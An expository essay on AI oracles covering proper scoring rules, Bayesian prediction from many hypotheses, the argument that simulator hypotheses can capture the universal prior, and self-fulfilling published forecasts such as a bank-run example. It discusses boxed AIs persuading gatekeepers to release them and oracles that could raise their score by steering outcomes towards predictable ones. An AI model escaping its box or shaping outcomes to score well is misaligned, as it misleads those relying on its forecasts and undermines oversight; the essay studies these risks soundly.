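# Two ways an oracle's forecast goes wrong: captured priors and self-fulfilling predictions

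## Oracles, scoring rules and prediction from many hypotheses

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions or makes forecasts. For example, someone asks it how likely a river is to flood this spring, it returns a probability, and people decide what to do about it. Researchers have discussed this design for well over a decade as a way to use a very capable AI system without giving it any power to act. An oracle's forecast can still fail in two ways that people often confuse. The oracle may have a distorted picture of the world, or its picture may be accurate but publishing the forecast changes the outcome. Distinguishing these failures requires understanding how people score an oracle's forecasts and where its probabilities come from.

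### Why build a system that only answers

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper on the design, compares the oracle with the "genie", an AI system that carries out its owner's wishes, and the "sovereign", which acts on its own goals. An oracle confined to text messages controls no machinery, so it can do harm only through people who read its answers.

The paper's more interesting argument is that a safe oracle should be far easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians would call an autonomous AI safe only if it had most of their values, and communists would want it to have quite different ones. Both groups would want a safe oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. Describing a group's values takes an enormous amount of detail, while describing "answer accurately" takes much less. The paper puts the gap at many orders of magnitude but warns readers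 not to take the estimate too literally.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) objects that an oracle's users reintroduce the question of values. Advice that helps a defender may also help an attacker, and an oracle that favours the defender needs a way to tell who deserves the help. This is a fair point about who should get answers, but it doesn't change which answers are accurate.

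Few people in this literature think that boxing an oracle is enough to make it safe. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. The usual worry is persuasion. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in five informal games and talked his human gatekeepers into releasing him in three of them. The gatekeepers stood to win only ten dollars by refusing, so the games are weak evidence about real systems, but they illustrate the worry. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the more general point that even a perfectly boxed AI can affect the world through its answers. This matters even if the oracle has no plan to escape. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system built to maximise the long-term accuracy of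 its predictions could do well by making the world more predictable.

The most developed current version of the idea tries to build a predictor that never acquires goals, whereas older proposals confined a finished superintelligence. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system they call Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor trained on a fixed dataset, and the training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. Developers could ask it questions directly or use it to check other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a software patch. Before anyone installs the patch, the predictor estimates the chance that it fixes the vulnerability and the chance that it disables an essential service.

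### Scoring a forecast

In an example from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), a newspaper has an oracle that forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, meaning that so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank may be unable to pay. Readers use the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw. The paper doesn't give the chance of a run when no forecast is published, so we will assume it is 10%. For now, we will also assume that nobody sees the forecast until the outcome is settled.

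The newspaper can reward the oracle with a fixed scoring rule, since it can't directly check a probability against a single outcome. A forecast of 10%, for example, is compatible with both a run and no run. The scoring rule is a function $S(p,i)$ that gives a number of points when the forecast was $p$ and outcome $i$ happened. Here $p$ is a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome, and $p_i$ is the probability the forecast gave to outcome $i$.

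Meteorologists got here first. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing about a quarrel over how to verify weather forecasts that had already lasted more than half a century. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, he was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The modern definition goes as follows. Let $q$ be the forecaster's true belief and write $S(p,q)$ for the score it expects, on that belief, from reporting $p$:

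$$S(p,q) = \sum_i q_i\, S(p,i).$$

The rule is proper if $S(q,q) \ge S(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, so that no report has a higher expected score than the actual belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. For an AI system, "belief" means the probability the system has arrived at, and an honest report matches it. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that treating an AI system as having explicit beliefs is an assumption.

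Two strictly proper rules do most of the work in this field. The logarithmic rule is

$$S(p,i) = \log p_i,$$

and the quadratic rule is

$$S(p,i) = 2p_i - \lVert p\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert p\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. The logarithmic rule is already everywhere in machine learning, because the usual training loss for large language models is its negative. Higher scores are better in both formulas. Waghmare and Ziegel follow the opposite convention, common in recent statistics, and count penalties to minimise; nothing changes except the sign.

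The bank makes the calculation short. With only two outcomes, let $p$ now stand for the reported chance of a run and $q$ for the oracle's belief. The quadratic rule gives $1 - 2(1-p)^2$ points if a run happens and $1 - 2p^2$ if it doesn't. Weight those by $q$ and $1-q$, collect terms, and the expected score is

$$1 - 2q(1-q) - 2(p-q)^2.$$

Only the last term contains $p$. It is zero when $p = q$ and negative otherwise, so the honest report wins. Under the logarithmic rule the expected score is $q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives $p = q$ again. For a belief of 10%, with natural logarithms, the numbers look like this:

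| Reported chance of a run | Quadratic score if a run happens | Quadratic score if no run | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −∞ |
| 10% | −0.62 | 0.98 | 0.82 | −0.33 |
| 30% | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.74 | −0.44 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | −0.46 | −2.08 |

The two rules treat overconfidence very differently. Rounding a 10% probability down to zero raises the expected loss by 0.02 points under the quadratic rule but makes it infinite under the logarithmic rule.

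A scoring rule can easily look sensible and still be improper. Suppose the newspaper awards $p_i$ points, the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. An oracle that believes an event has a 10% chance then expects 0.82 points for reporting 10% and 0.90 for reporting zero. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that the "skill scores" atmospheric scientists use to compare a forecaster against a reference forecast are generally improper, even when they start from a proper rule.

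The calculation assumes that $q$ stays fixed while $p$ varies, which is reasonable while the forecast is in the drawer. The part of the expected score that the oracle couldn't change, $1 - 2q(1-q)$, is 0.82 when the chance of a run is 10%, 0.50 when it is 50%, and 1 when the outcome is certain either way. This part is higher when the outcome is more predictable, but an oracle with no influence over the bank can't use that to raise its score.

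Proper scoring rules have a second limit, unrelated to the oracle's influence. They reward the oracle for reporting what it believes, but don't by themselves make its belief about the bank accurate. If an oracle wrongly believes the probability is 40%, it will calculate that reporting 40% maximises its expected score. Its true expected score is 0.64, where a better-informed oracle would get 0.82, and the shortfall only becomes visible as outcomes accumulate. So the quality of the forecast depends on how the oracle arrived at its belief.

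### Where the probability comes from

The standard idealised answer is a weighted mixture of hypotheses. The oracle starts with many accounts of how its data might arise and gives each a prior weight, which is the credence it gets before any data come in. Each hypothesis assigns some probability to the data that then arrive, and the oracle multiplies its weight by that probability. Rescaling the weights so that they add up to one gives the updated weights. The forecast is the average of the hypotheses' own forecasts, with the updated weights. In symbols, if hypothesis $k$ has prior weight $w_k$ and gives the data $D$ probability $P_k(D)$, then

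$$w_k' = \frac{w_k P_k(D)}{\sum_j w_j P_j(D)}, \qquad P(\text{run}\mid D) = \sum_k w_k' P_k(\text{run}\mid D).$$

An oracle has two hypotheses about the bank. If the bank is sound, the chance of a run is 5%. If it is fragile, the chance is 30%. The oracle starts with 90% of its weight on "sound" and 10% on "fragile", which gives a forecast of 7.5%. Then it learns that withdrawals rose last month. Such a rise had a probability of 20% for a sound bank and 45% for a fragile one. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.18 and 0.045, which rescale to 80% and 20%. One month of data has doubled the weight on "fragile", but "sound" is still much more likely. The new forecast is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

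The probability that a hypothesis assigns to a sequence of observations is the product of the probabilities it assigned to each one in turn, so the logarithm of that probability is the hypothesis's total logarithmic score. Reweighting the hypotheses therefore amounts to keeping a running score for each, starting from the logarithm of its prior weight.

The head start matters most when hypotheses fit the past data equally well. Suppose another hypothesis has assigned the same probability as "sound" to every observation so far, and differs only about what happens next week. No amount of past data can change the ratio between their probabilities, so the prior alone determines how much weight each gets in the forecast. The hypothesis that outside simulators produce the oracle's observations, and may alter what comes next, can be such a rival.

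The best-known idealised choice of prior is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after Ray Solomonoff, who invented the method of prediction built on it. It covers every hypothesis that some computer program can express. It is defined using a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program, and gives each program a weight of about $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with about a thousand times the weight. The programs must carry their own end markers, so that no program is the beginning of another and the weights add up to no more than one. The universal prior is a way of making Occam's razor precise, since simpler hypotheses start with more weight and no computable hypothesis starts at zero.

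The mixture is attractive because its total logarithmic score can never fall more than $L$ bits behind that of any $L$-bit program, however much data there is. The mixture's probability for the data is a sum over all programs, so it is at least as large as any single term, $2^{-L}P_k(D)$, and taking base-2 logarithms gives the bound. If a 1,000-bit program correctly describes the process behind the oracle's observations, the oracle's total score is at most 1,000 bits worse than that program's, which is almost nothing per observation over a long history.

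The guarantee limits the total loss but not how that loss is spread across forecasts. A ten-bit loss on one forecast means the oracle gave the actual outcome about a thousandth of the probability that the correct program gave it. A bound of 1,000 bits allows quite a few errors of that size, and they could fall on the questions people care about most.

The choice of universal machine can also affect the forecast. Switching to another machine changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. That number does not grow with more data, but it can be arbitrarily large, so for any finite history it may be large enough to matter.

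No computer can calculate the universal prior. To find the weight it gives a sequence of observations, one would have to know which programs eventually print that sequence, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever do so. The universal prior is therefore a theoretical standard, and real systems use something cruder. Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor with the same structure, in which a prior is conditioned on a dataset and a neural network is trained to approximate the result. They call the predictor honest when its outputs depend on the prior, the data and the type of model, but not on any preference about their consequences. They say that an honest predictor in this sense can still be wrong, and they list a bad prior among the causes.

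### Out of the drawer

Suppose the newspaper now prints the forecast, which the editor has so far kept locked away. A high number sends some depositors to the bank, and a low one may keep others at home, so the chance of a run is no longer fixed at 10% but depends on the forecast itself. An accurate forecast must now be a fixed point, a number that is still correct after people have read it. The calculation that showed honest reporting to be the oracle's best policy no longer applies as it stands, and the oracle's report can now affect how predictable the outcome is.

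Keeping every forecast secret would prevent self-fulfilling predictions, but it would also make the oracle useless. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that people consult an oracle precisely to be informed, and so influenced, by what it tells them.

Suppose the newspaper prints the oracle's forecast of 40%, and a week later there is a queue outside the bank. Were the oracle's beliefs right, or did hypotheses that deserved almost no weight raise the forecast from 10%? And did the forecast change the outcome by leading some people to join the queue after they read the paper?

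## How hypotheses about simulators can distort a forecast

Even if no depositor sees the newspaper's forecast, the oracle can still be badly wrong in a way that its past record wouldn't reveal. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this would probably happen to anyone who used the universal prior to make an important decision. He thought that the prior would give much of its weight to programs that contain whole civilisations, and that some of those civilisations would be trying to influence whoever was using it. Mark Xu developed the argument in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

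Each step of the argument is a definite claim, so we can look for the weak ones. The argument does sound like science fiction, and several people who take it seriously doubt that it matters in practice.

### The argument

The universal prior gives less weight to long programs but not to slow ones. A program of a few dozen bytes can carry a lot of weight even if it would take longer than the age of our universe to print anything.

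Some very short programs describe universes. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. He estimates that the rules take 4 to 6 bytes in a suitable language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life takes about 8, and an instruction for which cell to read, and how often, takes another 2. The total is roughly 16 bytes, and he considers 10 to 1,000 a reasonable range. The estimate for the starting pattern is the least certain, since it is the size of an eight-by-eight square in which Xu thinks a suitable pattern would fit.

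Suppose life appears in such a universe, spreads through it and works out that the laws of physics are simple. The inhabitants would then know that their universe has a noticeable share of the universal prior, and that their actions affect the predictions of anyone who uses it. Some of them may want to exploit this. They would look for places in other universes where someone is about to use the universal prior to make an important decision. They would then simulate those places and copy the data the predictor there has received to a location in their own universe where a short program could read it.

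For the newspaper's oracle, the copy would contain the deposit figures, the headlines and last month's rise in withdrawals. A simulator hypothesis is a program that runs the simulators' universe and reads the copy from the right spot, so it would match all of the oracle's data. It fits the past data as well as the true hypothesis does, so its influence on the forecast depends on the program's length.

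The true program may not be much shorter than the simulators' program, even though it doesn't involve a second universe. It has to describe our physics and also pick out one data feed from everything that exists, which means specifying a planet, a building and a cable. The simulators' program only has to describe their physics and specify where they write. It doesn't have to describe the newspaper, because the simulators found it themselves.

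Xu illustrates this kind of detour with an invented version of Python in which programmers must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and tell the computer to run it. Likewise, the shortest description of the oracle's data may go through a description of someone else's universe.

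Finally, at a moment they choose, the simulators stop copying and write something false, such as a report of a run on the bank, and the oracle's forecast shifts towards it. This is malign-prior capture (capture for short), in which simulator hypotheses that fit all past data carry enough weight to distort the forecast. If a hacker tampers with the newspaper's feed next week, that isn't capture, because he is part of the real future and a correct hypothesis would include him.

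### A lead of three bits

Suppose the oracle has only two programs left, the true one and a captured one that is three bits shorter. Both have fitted every observation so far. The three bits make the odds 8 to 1 in favour of the captured program, which has 8/9 of the total weight. The bank is going through a bad week, and the true chance of a run is 10% each day. The simulators have chosen this week to depart from the truth, and their program puts the chance at 90%. The oracle's forecast for the first day is

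$$\tfrac{8}{9}\times 90\% + \tfrac{1}{9}\times 10\% \approx 81\%.$$

The day passes without a run. The captured program gave that outcome a probability of 10% and the true program gave it 90%, so the odds for the captured program fall by a factor of nine. If the following days are calm too, the forecast recovers quickly:

| Calm days so far | Odds for the captured program | Its share of the weight | Forecast for the next day |
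|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 | 81% |
| 1 | 8 to 9 | 0.47 | 48% |
| 2 | 8 to 81 | 0.09 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 to 729 | 0.01 | 11% |

A captured program tends to lose weight when its forecast deviates from the true program's. Each calm day lowers its weight relative to the true program by about 3.2 bits, so the first one more than erases its lead. If a run happens on the first day instead, the odds become 72 to 1 in the captured program's favor.

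The universal prior's guarantee still holds. Since the true program starts with a ninth of the weight, the oracle can fall behind that program by at most $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. But the oracle loses 2.25 of those bits on the first calm day. Simulators who match the truth for years keep their 8-to-1 advantage, and they can save their one false forecast for a day when someone will rely on it.

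The first forecast depends heavily on how much longer the captured program is than the true one. If it were three bits longer, the forecast would be 19%. If it were ten bits longer, the forecast would be 10.1%, and the distortion would be too small to notice.

Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one which only predicts correctly. The program contains only a universe and a place to read from, and the switch follows from what the universe's inhabitants decide to do, so it adds no length.

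A better objection is that the oracle should eventually stop giving much weight to hypotheses about simulators. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a 2025 post, argues that if simulators interfere only at important moments, an oracle that gets through enough of those moments without interference should learn that it isn't in that kind of simulation. The learning could be slow, though, and the post allows that the possibility of interference might affect forecasts for many years.

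The same post quotes a reply by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, who points out that simulators can stop a simulation soon after interfering with it and use the computers to start a new one from an undisturbed copy. There would always be new simulations that matched all the data so far, so their combined weight need not fall. Dai imagines a trillion simulations running in parallel, each with about as much weight as the real world. Together they would have a lead of about 40 bits over the real world, so the simulators could cause many false forecasts before losing it.

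This gain is limited, however, because all the programs that read something out of the simulators' universe must share that universe's weight, no matter how many copies the simulators run. If their universe and ours are equally simple, the simulators can gain at most the number of bits that the true program needs to find the newspaper's feed.

### Which program is shorter?

The argument for a large saving is that the simulators can ignore anything unimportant. If one data stream in a quadrillion is worth influencing, ignoring the rest saves them about 50 bits. Xu instead starts from the simulators caring only about people whose version of the universal prior gives the simulators' universe a short description. He guesses that this holds in one universe in a million to one in a billion. Perhaps one decision in a thousand is then important enough to influence. Together, these two factors save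 between 30 and 40 bits.

Xu also estimates that it takes a million bytes or more of information to establish that someone is using the universal prior, with a particular universal machine, to make an important decision. Any program that fits the data must be at least that long, and the 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with life in it are tiny by comparison. This shows that a program with simulators could fit within that length, but not that it is shorter than the true program, which can use the same million bytes.

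Critics reply that the simulators must divide their efforts among many targets, so their hypothesis also needs extra information to single out the newspaper. Christiano thinks the amount is small because it is the logarithm of the number of predictions the simulators want to influence, whereas the true program must find one cable in a universe without any help.

A short program might save the same bits without simulators. It would pick a data stream that matters to some important decision-maker and print it faithfully throughout. Christiano answers that such a program has to contain a description of the universal prior, which may take more bits than describing a simple universe. His critics say that simulators have to work out the same description and would face the same overhead.

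One critic assigned about 30 bits to the faithful program and 96 to the simulators' program: 18 for life to appear, 18 for the reading to start late enough, 40 for the inhabitants to guess where to write, 15 for them to decide to write there and 5 for them to decide to deceive. A disadvantage of 66 bits would make capture negligible.

Christiano disputed most of the 96 bits. He thought a program could search for signals that someone had built to be found much more easily than it could search for important predictors. He noted that the last two items together imply that one civilisation in a million would try, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. The critic then cut the 40 bits to 25.

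I doubt anyone can settle the matter this way. The critic's own range for the 40-bit item was 18 to 150 bits, and a three-bit lead is enough to turn a 10% forecast into 81%.

### Could the simulators hit their target?

Even simulators with a short program would need to know what to write and where, but they can't see which part of their universe a program reads. For every program that prints a 1 when a certain cell is switched on, an equally long one prints a 0. Some critics conclude that deliberate control is impossible, because the simulators have no evidence about the effect of anything they write.

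I think the defenders have a good answer to this. A program that misreads the simulators' message prints nonsense, which doesn't match anyone's data, so it gets no weight. The simulators can write in many places and many codes at once, and only the successes count, so they don't need to be confident about any one place. A message only has to be easier for a short program to find than the newspaper's feed, which nobody designed to be easy for short programs to find.

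Xu considers a related worry, that the simplest way to read a universe is to start at its first moment, long before any life could interfere. But the true program also has to start reading late, when someone installs the newspaper's feed, and even a very late starting time can have a short description.

It is harder to see how simulators would predict the predictor. Because the universal prior is uncomputable, nobody in a computable universe can run it or simulate someone else running it. Simulators can model people who use a practical approximation, but practical predictors have to favour fast programs, and a program that evolves a civilisation before it prints anything is extremely slow. If this is right, the simulators can influence only the uncomputable predictor, which they can't understand.

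The argument works only if understanding a predictor well enough to steer it takes less computing power than running it. Defenders say such gaps are common. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess whose advice it will trust without simulating the whole government. A perfectly efficient predictor would leave no such gap, but real predictors waste a good deal of computation. A gap is therefore plausible, but it may not be large enough for simulators to predict a particular oracle in another universe.

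A full simulation of the oracle is also circular, because the oracle considers the simulators' universe as one of its hypotheses. The simulation therefore has to include the simulators, who are simulating the oracle. Each copy runs more slowly than the one outside it, so by the time the inner copy reaches the moment when the program reads the simulators' message, that moment has already passed for the simulators.

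A simulation fast enough to avoid this would create another problem, because the simulators could look up their own next action and do the opposite. Allowing random answers can remove the contradiction, but then the only consistent message may be noise.

The defenders reply that simulators needn't run the whole loop. A chess program can play well with a crude guess about its opponent's replies, and simulators might get by with similarly rough reasoning about other universes. Consistency can also leave more than noise. If only two of $2^{100}$ possible messages are consistent, narrowing the choice to those two conveys 99 bits. People on both sides asked for a formal model, but nobody had one, and I don't see how to judge the loop without one.

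### Would they bother?

Simulating other universes uses computing power that the simulators could spend on things they value. Xu answers that the computing power needed is roughly fixed, while the number of universes they might influence is large. Christiano adds that they could decide to act with a probability of only 1%, which would reduce their weight by less than 7 bits.

A critic objected that acting only some of the time reduces the benefits to the simulators as much as the drawbacks, so it can't make a bad strategy worthwhile. Christiano replied that influence isn't proportional to weight. Simulators who outweigh the true program by 1,000 to 1 control 99.9% of the forecast, and if they act only half the time they still control 99.8%. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the simulators greatly outweigh the true program, which is disputed.

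Different simulators might also push the forecast in different directions and cancel out. Xu doubts this, because a hypothesis's weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. Simulators with different values may also care about different decisions.

He also suggests that everyone might realise the universal prior is unsafe and stop using it, which would leave simulators with nothing to influence. This is somewhat reassuring for a careful civilisation, but it doesn't help the newspaper, whose oracle relies on a prior of this kind.

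### Is it a mistake to listen to simulators?

If simulator hypotheses have most of the weight, the oracle may be right to take them seriously. The universal prior is supposed to be an ideal way of forming beliefs, so if it assigns a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners are about to interfere, perhaps we should too. On this view, capture is a correct belief about a strange situation rather than the result of an attack.

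The 2025 post partly rejects roughly this view, which its author used to hold, because of what the universal prior leaves out. A predictor built on that prior doesn't start with the assumption that it is running on a computer. Under the prior, its data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. It is therefore unexpected that the data come from sensors attached to a predictor on an inhabited planet. Simulators explain this very well, because they would only care about influencing decision-makers.

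People have no reason to be surprised by this, since we already know that anything that makes forecasts about our universe is a physical part of it. Capture is a distortion because the simulator hypothesis gets credit for explaining something that needed no explanation.

The post compares the reasoning to an argument for God's existence, which says that I was unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in me. I find this comparison the most convincing account of what goes wrong, because it applies even if simulators exist.

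The change of mind is only partial. The simulators' universe still has to be simple, and it must produce intelligent life without having intelligence written into its rules. Intelligent life probably has to arise fairly early, because specifying a very late moment may take too many bits. The inhabitants must then care a great deal about other universes and have enough computing power to act on that concern. The post's guess is that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

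### An alien treaty

Capture doesn't require the universal prior. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* illustrates this with a story in which humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always tries honestly to predict what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and humanity must decide whether to give in or go to war. Humanity asks the oracle how likely the President is to approve of the decision ten years later if it fights, and how likely if it gives in.

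By any ordinary calculation, humanity would win, and the President would be happier with war. But the oracle considers how little computation it would take to simulate an oracle at a moment like this. The simulation would need to include only the oracle and its observations, and there might be millions of such simulations for every real case. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation.

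The oracle then infers that the simulators probably favour the aliens, because the aliens' values look more typical of likely civilisations than human values do. Such simulators would show the oracle a President who disapproves after a war and approves after a surrender. The oracle therefore forecasts that the President is more likely to approve of surrender, and humanity signs an unfair treaty.

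The simulators in this story win by running many copies, so the length of programs doesn't matter. In Christiano's version, they win by having a short description. According to the post, the universal prior becomes relevant if the universe is infinite. There would then be infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, and the oracle would need some way of weighting them, such as by description length.

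A proper scoring rule wouldn't have helped, because the oracle reported exactly what it believed. The post attributes the error partly to a difference between the oracle's position and everyone else's. A farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good point if he existed, but the simulation it has in mind includes nothing of him except the sentence it just heard.

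The post's broader objection is that people asked for the wrong quantity. A decision about war matters far more in the real world than in a low-compute simulation that its owners will soon switch off. People who care about the consequences should give more weight to the case in which their choice has large ones, even if that case is improbable. A bare probability of presidential approval counts every simulated President as much as the real one. The newspaper's question about the bank has the same weakness because it is only about how likely the oracle is to observe a run.

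The mathematician and AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy also thinks the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior. In a review posted under Xu's article, she argues that capture threatens any sufficiently powerful system that favours simple explanations, can work out what kinds of simulators are likely to exist, and has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. The last condition matters because such hypotheses must explain why the system observes the world from one particular place, and simulators provide an explanation. Xu had suggested that the difficulty of computing the universal prior might make the problem irrelevant to real systems. Kosoy thinks this is too optimistic, though she describes her case as informal and leaves the formal analysis for later.

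The alien-treaty post is closer to Xu on this. It concedes that probably none of this matters in the real world, at least in what it calls the intermediate term, and that a truthful oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons. I think that is fair for now. The case for capture consists entirely of arguments and guesses about program lengths, and none of these writers reports capture in a working system.

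## How a published forecast changes what it forecasts

Even when an oracle's beliefs are accurate, its forecast can go wrong once the newspaper prints it, because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Economists and sociologists have written about this effect for nearly a century.

To separate this failure from capture, we assume for now that the oracle gives no weight to simulator hypotheses and knows exactly how readers will react to any number it publishes.

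### From a rumour to a theorem

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people who read a forecast may act in ways that make it false (Perdomo, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, 2025). He thought this problem affected predictions about the social world in general, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023).

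The best-known illustration of a self-fulfilling prophecy is a bank run. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes the Last National Bank, an invented bank that is solvent and thriving in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens others, and the bank fails within two days. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. In a footnote, he called a forecast that prevents its own fulfilment a "suicidal prophecy". He also pointed out that astronomers' predictions do not affect the orbit of Halley's comet.

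Merton also explained why people are slow to notice such errors. Whoever spread the rumour can cite the bank's collapse as proof that they were right all along.

The idea has since acquired other names. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, mentions "bootstrapped induction" and the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect". Machine-learning researchers call it performative prediction, after a framework that Perdomo and colleagues proposed in 2020. A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts.

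Philosophers still disagree about what makes a prediction self-fulfilling or self-defeating. On one popular account, it is enough that the way someone disseminates the prediction helps make it true or false. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, thinks this is too broad. Suppose a scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors cover the prediction because their readers may find it interesting, without forming a view on whether it is right, and their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. The popular account would count this prediction as self-fulfilling, even though nobody acted on a belief in it.

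Harel's own account compares two periods. A theory is self-defeating if its earlier prediction was true, people then came to believe its next prediction of the same quantity, and their reaction was enough to make that one false. A theory is self-fulfilling if the earlier prediction was false and people's reaction to believing the next one was enough to make it true. With this comparison, scientists don't need to know what would have happened if nobody had believed the prediction, which they can't observe.

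This is a sensible test for a theory that makes definite predictions. But the oracle only gives probabilities, and Harel allows that a version of the test for those may be possible. Scoring an oracle also depends on how the chance of a run varies with the published number, regardless of whether readers believed the forecast or merely reacted to the headline.

### Forecasts that survive publication

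Let $p$ be the published chance of a run and $f(p)$ the true chance once people have read it. The response function $f$ was flat while the forecast stayed in the drawer, since the chance was 10% whatever the oracle wrote. For the printed forecast, Oesterheld and colleagues made up this function:

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

If the newspaper prints a forecast of 40%, the chance of a run becomes 35.5%. The forecast is then nearly right, although it would have been badly wrong if it had not been published.

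In this notation, a fixed point is a forecast with $f(p) = p$. The product in the formula is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the bank has three fixed points. An oracle could publish any of them and be accurate.

An accurate forecast always exists if $f$ is continuous and the number of outcomes is finite. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, and a separate paper by the economist Herbert Simon showed this in 1954, using a theorem of Brouwer's to answer Morgenstern. With two outcomes, a graph is enough. Draw $f$ on a square, together with the diagonal where the outcome's probability equals the forecast. At a forecast of 0% the curve can't be below the diagonal, and at 100% it can't be above it. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is accurate. For more outcomes, the proof uses Brouwer's theorem. Grunberg and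 Modigliani were interested in prices, and Simon in elections, where voters may flock to the predicted winner or rally to the underdog.

Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point if the response always shrinks differences between forecasts by at least some fixed proportion. For example, forecasts ten points apart might produce outcomes at most nine points apart. Readers' response to the bank forecast doesn't meet this condition. Between 30% and about 77%, each extra point in the published forecast adds more than a point to the chance of a run, which lets the curve cross the diagonal three times.

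The assumption that $f$ has no jumps may not hold. Harel collects objections from earlier writers, who point out that voters see rounded percentages and that shoppers treat $40 quite differently from $39.99. In the bank example, a regulator might guarantee all deposits whenever the published forecast reaches 30%. If the chance of a run is 5% with the guarantee and 40% without it, every forecast below 30% is too low and every forecast from 30% upwards is too high, so the oracle can't publish an accurate number. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related problem in a model of markets. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

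Randomising the forecasts partly solves this problem. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn from data to publish randomised forecasts that pass a chosen collection of statistical tests, however many jumps the response function has. But the guarantee covers only those tests. In the regulator's case, an oracle that makes daily forecasts could publish 29.9% on five days out of seven and 30% on the other two. The chance of a run would then average exactly 30%, and the forecasts would average very nearly the same, but runs would occur on 40% of the days with a 29.9% forecast.

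Readers may also respond in ways nobody could have foreseen. In another of Harel's examples, a physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and an engineer who would otherwise never have thought about asteroids invents a way to stop it. Oesterheld and colleagues let $f$ average over whatever the oracle is unsure about, so an uncertain oracle still has a response function, but that function may predict readers' responses poorly.

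Oesterheld and colleagues also use "self-fulfilling" too broadly, applying it to any fixed point. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is a fixed point, but the sun would have risen anyway. One stricter usage requires at least two possible fixed points, so that a different forecast could also have come true. By that standard 10% is self-fulfilling for the bank, because 90% was also a fixed point. Merton's definition would exclude 10%, which was already correct before publication, and include 90%, which was not. The distinction matters in practice because an oracle with only one fixed point available can't choose among several prophecies that would all come true. That makes the situation safer in one respect, but the oracle may have a reason to avoid the one accurate forecast.

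### Announcing a certain run

If a forecast $p$ stays unpublished, it affects only the last term of the expected quadratic score, $1 - 2q(1-q) - 2(p-q)^2$, where $q$ is the probability of the event. Publishing the forecast changes $q$ to $f(p)$, so $p$ then affects both the $2q(1-q)$ and $2(p-q)^2$ terms. A forecast is performatively optimal if it maximises $S(p, f(p))$, the expected score when the forecast's own effect is counted.

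Oesterheld and colleagues give the bank's response function and its fixed points but don't work out the scores. The figures below are a fresh calculation from their formula:

| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 40% | 35.5% | 0.538 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
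| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The quadratic rule treats the two outcomes alike, so the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% tie at 0.82. The forecast of 60% is just as accurate but scores 0.52 because the outcome is much harder to predict.

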